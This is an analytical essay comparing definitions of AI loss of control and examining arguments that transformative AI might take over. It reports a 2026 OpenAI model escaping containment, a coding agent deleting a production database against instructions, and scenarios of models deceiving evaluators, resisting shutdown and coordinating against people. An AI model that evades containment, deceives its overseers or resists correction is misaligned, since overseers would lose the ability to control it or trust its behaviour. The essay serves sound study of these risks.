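The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the longest definition of loss of control. An AI system meets the definition if it acts contrary to its instructions or programming, departs from rules that its designers or operators set, alters its operating rules or safety limits without permission, works beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

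| Definition | How capable the AI must be | What people lose | Can they get it back? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report (2025) | General-purpose, no level given | Anyone's control | No clear path | None |
| Safety Report (2026) | General-purpose, no level given | Anyone's control | Impossible or extremely costly | None |
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | "Advanced" | Human control | No clear path | None |
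| EU Code of Practice | A general-purpose model | Reliable ability to direct, modify or shut down | Possibly with ease | None |
| RAND (2025) | General-purpose and autonomous | Oversight that adequately constrains the AI | Not specified | Potentially catastrophic consequences |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Obedience to instructions, rules, limits or goals | Not specified | In one of the seven clauses |

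### Where the definitions differ

None of the six definitions sets a level of intelligence. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus came closest, with "such as AGI" after "advanced AI systems", but the 2026 edition omits those words. Stix and colleagues found that some other writers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than people, and others to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which is nearly circular, since a machine is presumably capable enough if people cannot control it. A definition can also set a minimum level of ability indirectly, by requiring that control be hard to regain. The 2026 Safety Report treats its scenarios as requiring substantially greater capabilities than AI had early that year, because a system would have to defeat people's attempts to regain control. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill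 has no such condition, so a weak chatbot that strays from its instructions could meet its definition.

Control also differs from oversight. People oversee a system if they can see what it is doing and step in, and they control it if they can get it to do what they want. An engineer may watch every dial on an overheating reactor and still be unable to cool it. RAND's wording combines the two ideas by referring to oversight that fails to constrain the AI. The phrase "beyond human oversight", which METR has used, could apply to a system that behaves perfectly but that nobody checks. The Singapore Consensus defines control in its glossary as monitoring a system and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired, which makes oversight part of control.

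Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. If thieves stole a model and it obeyed them, its developer would have lost control of it, but it would not be outside anyone's control, so the Safety Report's definition would exclude the theft. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might include it, because the model would be breaking its designers' rules, although the thieves could argue that they were now its operators.

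The most important practical difference between the definitions is whether control must be hard to regain. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped an entire production database although its user had told it to change nothing. This fits the EU Code's definition because the user had failed to direct the system reliably, but it doesn't fit the Safety Report's because regaining control was simple.

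Stix and colleagues also pointed out that the 2025 Safety Report did not settle whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is extremely difficult and expensive but still possible. The 2026 wording includes them. It also shifts the definition from what people can see at the time ("no clear path") to how hard recovery really is ("extremely costly or impossible"). Suppose an AI system spreads across thousands of computers and nobody knows how to stop it, until a student finds a simple fix a week later. During that week there was no clear path, but recovery turned out to be easy.

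RAND's definition is the strictest about harm. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill mentions harm to humanity only in its last clause, so on a literal reading the other six kinds of behaviour count even if they are harmless. One could argue from the word "otherwise" in that clause that the drafters thought of all seven as harmful. The remaining definitions would cover an AI that ran the world well without anyone's permission, though some people would call that a harm too. Barrett and colleagues cite Francesca Gomez's view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself.

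The 2026 Safety Report's definition is the most useful of these for debates about existential catastrophe, because it covers only failures where recovery is at least extremely costly, and people can learn from failures they can reverse. It is less useful to a company deciding when to intervene, because by the time recovery is extremely costly, the company has missed its chance. The company would have had an earlier warning under the EU Code's lower threshold.

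### Active and passive loss

The Safety Report also distinguishes two ways of losing control. In an active loss, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In a passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI, perhaps because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can effectively oversee them or step in.

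According to the 2026 Safety Report, an active loss of control would depend on three conditions. AI must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. A passive loss could happen even if every AI system followed every order. For example, a government might let AI decide all benefit claims and, over twenty years, dismiss the staff who knew how to assess them. Officials could still switch the system off, but millions of people would go unpaid while the government relearned the work.

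The officials in this case can still direct, modify and shut down the model, so the case is hard to fit under the EU Code's definition, even though that definition is otherwise broader than the Safety Report's. It comes closer to the Safety Report's idea of control that people can regain only at extreme cost. However, the Safety Report's 2026 edition restricts its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and partly covers passive ones under risks to human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus expressly includes both.

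An active loss of control can occur even if the AI hasn't developed unwanted goals. A person might build or instruct an AI to undermine control, out of malice or in the belief that people should have less control over AI. The 2026 Safety Report adds that users who grow attached to AI systems might try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. Some cases are neither clearly active nor clearly passive. The Singapore Consensus warns that people might deliberately release highly independent agents, and points to existing projects in which agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. In such cases, people choose to give up control of the AI altogether rather than to rely on it.

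Barrett and colleagues treat the speed of a loss of control as separate from whether the loss is active or passive. People often imagine an active loss as sudden and a passive one as slow, but an active loss could be slow if a misaligned system gathered influence quietly for years, and a passive loss could be fast if a government in a crisis handed over vital decisions in a week.

### Four kinds of control

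The definitions so far describe how people lose control, but not the control they had before. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control:** the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** the car applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
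- **Intention-based control:** the car infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Yampolskiy calls this "aligned" control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, renamed it to avoid confusion with AI alignment in general.
- **Delegated control:** the car does not wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

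Under explicit control, the passenger in a self-driving car decides everything, even if that means stopping somewhere dangerous. Under implicit control, the car chooses where to stop, and under intention-based control it also works out why the passenger wants to stop. Under delegated control, the car decides whether to stop at all. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is then in control, even if it treats the passenger kindly.

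Explicit control has its own problems, because no system can fully comply with the order "Disobey me" and people give orders that are contradictory, careless or malicious. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) similarly argues that control in general is not enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices themselves. Yampolskiy infers that people can have control or safety but not both. Uuk and colleagues see more of a trade-off, in which developers give up some control over what a system does by giving it more freedom to interpret requests.

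Yampolskiy is right that delegation gives up some control, but how much depends on whether people can take it back. A passenger who lets a taxi driver choose the route gives up control of the route, but keeps control of the journey if the driver would still stop when asked. Yampolskiy's car is troubling because nothing in the example shows that the passenger could overrule it. Delegation may also become harder to reverse as people forget how to do the work, which is how a passive loss of control happens.

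Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They argue that people who cannot predict a system's actions cannot reliably control them. That seems too strong, because people only need to predict whether the system will stay within its limits. Nobody can predict each move of a good chess program, for example, but its owner can rely on it to play chess and can close it at any time.

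Control is also different from alignment. Uuk and colleagues regard alignment with developers' objectives as sufficient for control but not necessary, since good safety measures might restrain a misaligned system. Whether it is sufficient depends on how alignment is defined. Yampolskiy quotes a formal definition from Worley, under which an AI *A* is aligned with a human *H* if, for any two choices *x* and *y*, *U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) implies *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*). Here *U* measures how much each of them values a choice, so whenever the human likes *y* at least as much as *x*, the AI does too. This definition does not require the AI to follow commands or to have an off switch, so an AI could match a person's preferences today and still be impossible to redirect if the person changes their mind tomorrow. If developers also intend a system to remain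 open to correction, and it reliably does, then aligning it with their objectives also keeps it under their control.

### Controlling AI and controlling what people care about

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even people who write extensively about loss of control seldom define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. Under these qualifications, a person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sun when it rises, and a person who cannot live for a thousand years has not lost control.

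The more familiar idea of control is a relation between two things. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, system A controls system B if A can bring about the states it desires by influencing B. Chin and colleagues also define control in terms of desired states, but without a system B. They use the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but remains hungry because he cannot cook. The farmer controls the field, but only as a means to getting a meal.

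Four requirements follow from their definition:

1. **Setting goals.** People must be able to choose goals and to change them later. A group fails at this if its members cannot agree, or if it remains stuck with a goal that it no longer wants.
2. **A working control loop.** People, or the systems that they use, must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, again and again until they reach the goal. Biased or late information, indecision and badly timed action can each break the loop.
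3. **Requisite variety.** They must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. This includes physical power, but also how quickly and how often they can act.
4. **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts of a system must serve its larger goals and must not work against one another.

Suppose a town lets AI run its waterworks because residents want clean water at a low price. If the AI's reports don't show a slow rise in contamination, the control loop has failed at sensing. If a pump breaks in a way the AI cannot handle and no one remembers how to work the valves by hand, the town lacks the variety of responses it needs. If the AI saves electricity by letting the water pressure fall, its sub-goal is misaligned with what residents want. Any of these disruptions could make residents lose control of their water, even if the AI doesn't gain control of anything.

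Conversely, residents might be unable to give the AI any orders and still get clean water reliably, especially if they could change to another supplier. For Chin and colleagues, people can control the things they care about without controlling AI directly. Writers often treat the claim that people will lose control of AI systems and the claim that they will therefore lose their influence over the world as one, but the second needs a separate argument.

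On this view, control also depends on who has it and at what level. A family that cannot choose its electricity supplier may still be able to choose where to live. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may have control that the citizens lack. This lets Chin and colleagues answer an objection they attribute to Lee, that people never controlled technology and so have nothing to lose. People may never have had complete control, but they have had some control over some things, and they can lose it.

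The definition is very broad. Its makers accept that AI far below superintelligence can already cause loss of control in this sense, and that other things have long done so. "Loss of control", which many readers associate with human extinction, therefore also covers the failure of a water pump, and the definition is informative only when a writer specifies who has lost control of what. It also leaves open whether control is good. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not.

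### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues took another approach to the disagreement. Instead of choosing one definition, they sorted possible events by how bad they would be. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI from doing more damage and by halting the process it has already started. They distinguish three degrees:

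- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, 12 of which had enough detail for them to estimate the financial cost of the outcome. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others were two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a major war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

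Their scale runs from 0, for a cost of one dollar, to 100, for about 550 trillion dollars, which is their figure for extinction. It is logarithmic, so each step multiplies the cost:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Deviation, the lowest category, ends at a score of 62, or about 1.4 billion dollars. Stix and colleagues took this limit from a 2011 American government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least a billion dollars, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only 100 million dollars for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, which would have made the category much smaller. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost 30 billion dollars, a score of 71, so none of them is a deviation. The category is therefore based on the government's threshold rather than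 on any scenario in the literature.

A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the chart contains no more information than a ranking by cost. The method cannot detect a loss that is high in severity but low in persistence, which is how Uuk and colleagues summarise a bounded loss. It would also miss the opposite, such as a minor rule that an AI enforces and nobody can ever remove.

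Stix and colleagues left out disempowerment because its effects are so uncertain. This omission matters for control because people could become rich and safe while losing all say over their future, at no obvious economic cost. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that the boundaries are not exact. Extinction may also be over-represented among the 12 because its economic cost is easier to estimate than that of messier outcomes. The three degrees are still useful for describing how serious an event was, but they do not measure how close people are to a worse one. Stix and colleagues use a separate concept for that, the "state of vulnerability".

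### The September 2026 incident at OpenAI

A recent case shows how much the choice of definition matters. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

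TechSpot also reported that a kill switch had failed. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October, after a series of incidents, OpenAI ended internet access for its most advanced models during training. OpenAI said that by November it had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

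| Definition | Was this a loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report (2025) | No | OpenAI had a clear way to regain control |
| Safety Report (2026) | No | Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | No | OpenAI had a clear way to regain control |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | OpenAI could not reliably keep the model within its limits |
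| RAND (2025) | Unclear | Oversight failed to constrain the model, but no catastrophe followed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, read literally | The model went beyond its operators' rules and its intended scope |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, briefly | The developer failed to steer the model reliably |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, over one goal | OpenAI failed to keep the model offline but could still halt its work |
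| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | The known harm was small, and OpenAI contained it |

Whether the incident counts as a loss of control under the EU Code depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI could direct the model most of the time, but a restriction that a model can get past is not reliable. If the kill switch failed as reported, the "shut down" part of the definition would apply too. RAND's definition is hard to apply because of the word "potentially". Reaching a chatbot was not catastrophic, though someone could argue that a more capable model with the same access might have caused a catastrophe. That argument would make almost any escape count as a loss of control.

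The cost of the incident complicates two of the other verdicts. An 11-day pause in work on a leading company's best models is expensive, and the 2026 Safety Report gives no figure for "extremely costly", in its definition or elsewhere. But most of the expense seems to have come from caution rather than from recapturing the model. The cost-based scale of Stix and colleagues has no obvious way to separate the two, so a more careful response could make an incident appear worse.

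The incident resembles an active loss of control more than a passive one, because the model got past a restriction and nobody had delegated the decision to it. That does not establish that the model was seeking power or trying to escape human control, since an agent might go around a barrier only because the barrier blocks its task.

Small changes to the story would change which definitions apply. If the model had copied itself to computers that OpenAI could never find or reach, the Safety Report's definition would probably apply even if the copies did nothing harmful. If it had instead caused a blackout costing 20 billion dollars and OpenAI had stopped it the next day, the event would count as a bounded loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale, and RAND's definition would very likely cover it. The Safety Report's definition would still not apply, provided that stopping the model had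 been easy.

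## Why might transformative AI take control from people?

A model can get around a barrier because the barrier blocks its task, without valuing freedom for its own sake. The main argument that an active loss of control could happen builds on this point. A capable agent could pursue almost any goal more effectively with more power, so if people gave it the wrong goal, it might have reason to resist correction.

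### Instrumental convergence

Suppose a company builds an AI agent to prove mathematical theorems. The agent could use money to rent more computers or pay mathematicians to help. It would prove fewer theorems if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. Money, continued operation and an unchanged goal would therefore all help it prove more theorems, although nobody told it to seek any of them. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical debate, uses a version of this example.

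Philosophers call the general claim instrumental convergence. Bostrom claimed in 2012, in a passage Thorstad (2024) quotes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The usual candidates include survival, self-improvement and resources, which writers on AI risk tend to group as "power".

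*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) loosely defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. This makes it almost true by definition that power helps with most goals. The disputes are over what counts as power for a particular agent, and whether that agent would try to get it. An agent whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money. It is doubtful that even self-improvement always counts, because an AI that could not control the goals of its improved successor might prefer to stay as it was. Bales and colleagues attribute this last argument to Salib.

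An agent that sought power might still be harmless if it had good goals. Bostrom argues that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept it if intelligence means skill at choosing means. But they think that only an AI that could also reflect on its own goals could threaten humanity, and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would not conclude that it ought to win if it were made more intelligent.

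The orthogonality thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. People's safety will depend on the goals AI systems actually develop, which depend on training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good results and adjust it so that it earns more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them instead of winning. A system may also learn a goal that fits the reward only during training. Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places with no monsters.

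### Cotra's path from training to takeover

These mistakes happened in games, where they cost nothing. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes how ordinary commercial training might produce a far more serious one. In this essay, transformative AI means AI that brings about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in science and technology. Cotra argues that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

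- **Racing forward:** companies train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined.
- **Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far:** companies train a large neural network on many difficult tasks, with rewards based on human judgement and other measures of performance. Larger models and harder tasks are enough to turn this method into AI that can advance science on its own.
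- **Naive safety effort:** companies work hard to make models behave well in everyday use, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra found the assumption about training plausible. She adopted the other two without believing them, to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover. Her story concerns an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex:

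1. Magma trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally to earn reward on tasks such as programming, games and business advice.
2. Alex becomes good at making creative plans for long-term goals, because Magma wants a model that can do research.
3. Alex also comes to understand that it is a model in training, and what its human evaluators know, want and overlook. Cotra calls this situational awareness.
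4. It learns to "play the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the evaluators and deceiving them whenever that earns more reward.
5. Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. Technology advances so fast that people can no longer follow what the copies are doing.
6. Once the copies are likely to succeed, seizing control becomes a better way to secure reward, or almost anything else they might be pursuing, than continuing to please people.

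The argument depends most on the fourth step. Suppose evaluators judge 98 answers in 100 correctly but prefer a comforting falsehood in the other two. A model that is always honest gets full reward 98 times, while one that is honest only when honesty is rewarded gets it 100 times. Training therefore favours the second model. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the fact. Better-informed evaluators would narrow the gap, but even perfect ones would only reward the two models equally.

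In the laboratory, the result might be no worse than flattery and office politics. The danger in Cotra's essay comes with deployment, when events move so fast that Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They can then reward Alex only on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. Because the transformation of the world itself loosens human control in this scenario, the essay is one of the most direct links between transformative AI and the loss of human control.

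A takeover could follow even if Alex did not care about reward. Cotra compares an Alex with other motives to an advanced alien species whose wishes would be better served if humans did not control it. Alex could turn out to be benevolent, but training would not particularly favour that, because a benevolent Alex and a selfish one would both have played the training game and behaved identically in the laboratory.

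If Magma caught Alex attempting something alarming, its obvious response would be to punish Alex and test for similar behaviour, which Cotra expects would teach Alex patience. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* illustrates the problem with an argument between two employees. One points to a chart on which dangerous incidents have almost disappeared as models have become more powerful. The other replies that the models may have become better at not getting caught.

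This reasoning is hard to refute, which is also a weakness. Good behaviour could mean that training has worked or that the model is deceiving people and biding its time. Cotra could name few practical experiments that would have changed her mind in 2022, because models at the time lacked the awareness to play the training game. Researchers have since run experiments on deception directly. She would have been reassured if researchers could repeatedly predict particular ways in which training fails to find the most rewarding behaviour. For example, they might correctly predict that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones instead, even though it can recognise red. This is a demanding standard for optimists to meet. Her argument gives good reason to think that training rewards some deception, but much weaker reason to think that it would make models generally willing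 to overthrow people.

Each assumption affects the argument differently. If every company and government stopped before building models that could defeat humanity, this kind of takeover could not happen. Cotra doubted they would all stop, because somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would probably continue and others would feel pressure to get there first. If training on human feedback did not scale far enough, Alex would never exist, and anyone worried about a different training method would need a separate argument. If companies made a serious effort to prevent takeover, the outcome would depend on whether their methods worked. Cotra mentioned inspecting a model's internal computation and using AI to help people supervise it, and she did not claim that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid.

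### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers how likely each part of a more general argument is, whereas Cotra tells one story under fixed assumptions. The argument covers AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They have *advanced capability* if they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They do *agentic planning* if they make and carry out plans based on models of the world. They have *strategic awareness* if those models represent reasonably accurately what gaining or keeping power would achieve.

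The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Ability |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | Demand for that ability |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Control |
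| **High-impact failures:** some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | Control |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Control |
| **Catastrophe:** the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Value of the outcome |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. He called this figure highly unstable. It varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and pessimistic inputs raised it to about 40% while optimistic ones lowered it to about 0.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

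He gave 80% to strong incentives because planning seems useful for so many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might do the work without it. He gave only 40% to alignment difficulty because a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, not in every imaginable one, and developers can limit both its abilities and its circumstances. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system hid them.

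A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, laws and perhaps international bans, just as nuclear accidents helped to cut the use of nuclear power in some countries. But such corrections could come too late if AI improved very quickly, or fail if safe systems were so much more expensive or less capable that cautious companies fell behind. He also thought systems with long-term goals might behave well for years after release. Unlike a nuclear leak, an AI system might also work against the people trying to contain it.

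Changing one premise at a time shows where the result is most sensitive:

| Change | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility rises to 100% | 7.9% |
| Alignment difficulty rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Alignment difficulty falls to 10% | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment falls to 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe falls to 40% | 2.2% |

Being certain that people will be able to build APS systems would multiply the estimated risk by only about 1.5, while being certain either that alignment will be difficult or that disempowerment will occur would multiply it by 2.5. Disagreements about when powerful AI will arrive therefore affect this calculation less than disagreements about whether people can control it.

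If people were certain to have both the means and a strong motive to build these systems, Carlsmith's original figures would imply a 9.9% chance of this particular catastrophe by 2070. His later estimate put the overall risk above 10%, which would imply a risk of more than 19% under the same assumption if he had kept his original probabilities for feasibility and incentives. Neither figure supports treating powerful AI and the loss of control as the same event.

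APS systems differ somewhat from transformative AI. A system superb at hacking and persuasion might qualify as APS without changing the economy, and a surveillance tool might transform politics without making plans, as an APS system must. The high-impact failures premise could also be true without a loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense, if people stopped the systems without undue difficulty or expense. Disempowerment would always involve such a loss of control, because it is permanent by definition.

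### How AI might win by numbers

Disempowerment requires AI to overcome people who are trying to stop it. Bostrom and others have imagined a superintelligence that does this with new weapons, hacking and manipulation. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI with roughly human ability could do it too, because there could be so much of it. By "defeat", he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

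Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies:

number of copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

Suppose, for illustration, that training took 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computers used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million, based on Cotra's biological anchors report. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research to make each computer run more copies.

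Amodei expects fewer but faster copies. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 200 million people, but they would often have to wait for slower events in the physical world.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might not stop AI systems, because they could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or falsify records so that a company thought its machines were doing useful work. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too, and that rebels can start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. A balance of power between companies would not help if their AI systems cooperated with one another against people.

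*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether the economy could absorb hundreds of millions of AI copies as workers in about a year, or use them outside certain sectors, but still considers a takeover plausible with fewer copies. It seems more doubtful that the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems consistently coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons to another essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. If most copies reported suspicious behaviour to their owners, their numbers would help to protect people. His calculation makes disempowerment more plausible if misaligned systems are already common and working together, but it is not evidence that they will be.

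### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. The best-known results are by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and a small example illustrates them. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads only to being switched off, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three further states. If the four possible final states carry four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies beyond the second door. The best policy therefore avoids being switched off in three quarters of cases. With 99 states beyond the second door, it would do so in 99% of cases.

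Developers, however, do not choose rewards at random. Most random strings of letters are nonsense, but this does not help predict what a novelist will write. Thorstad calls this problem designer neutrality. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they need to use some judgement. Choosing good rewards may be difficult, but showing this requires a separate argument.

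Thorstad also separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often merge:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents with many different goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

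Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Only catastrophic goal pursuit supports the fear of disempowerment, and he finds that the theorems do not establish it. Turner's results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are far less extreme than ruling the world.

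An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, describes an outcome closer to catastrophe. It divides the universe into regions and gives a superintelligent agent the goal of maximising the sum of the values it assigns to each. The agent is willing to strip resources from any region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use them better elsewhere. This would be disastrous for people who lived in such a region. But the model assumes that the agent does not care what happens where people live, and critics dispute this assumption.

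Thorstad finds it implausible that an AI able to defeat humanity would think simply enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe, as such models assume. He also notes that some of the threats have simple technical fixes. Since existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements, he sees no reason to assume that more advanced ones would fail to understand why disempowering people is wrong.

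The last objection is weaker than the others, because an AI can understand a moral rule without caring about it. Alex would understand its evaluators' morals very well, and would use that knowledge to please them. Cotra also rejects the idea that only a psychopathic AI would rebel, since ordinary humans might well revolt if a group with different values had near-absolute control over them. But this comparison holds only if an AI would resent control as people do, and nothing in the training story establishes that.

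Thorstad's criticisms are convincing against the theorems, but less so against Cotra's and Carlsmith's arguments. Cotra makes specific claims about what developers would reward, and Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function. Both still have to explain why an AI would want power strongly enough to gamble on a takeover. Suppose an AI values success at *S*, failure at *F* and continued cooperation at *B*, and has a probability *p* of succeeding. An attempt is worthwhile only if *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*. If cooperation gives it 90% of what it could gain by winning, and failure gives it nothing, it needs more than a 90% chance of success. Carlsmith has since put more weight on this trade-off. It suggests that weaker systems might find cooperation attractive, but it offers little protection against an AI that could take over easily.

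### Objections to multiplying the premises

Critics argue that Carlsmith's method can underestimate the risk, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number, even if each is high. Ten premises at 90% each, for example, give a combined probability of only 35%. People may also set the individual probabilities too low, because they hesitate to assign 99% to anything or fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. Someone estimating the chance of disempowerment, for instance, should picture a world in which misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage and governments have failed to prevent it.

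Carlsmith knew of the problem and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He acknowledged that this test was limited because he was already used to the longer version. He also replied that some events do require many things to happen, and that a single overall guess can hide this. His premises leave out some routes to the same catastrophe, such as people releasing dangerous systems that did not look attractive, so he would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate.

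In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, estimated the probability of each premise in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their estimates with his.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
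| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument, that powerful AI will be built and will be hard to align. Their figures for it multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they gave the second half, that people will fail to cope with such AI, a combined probability of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

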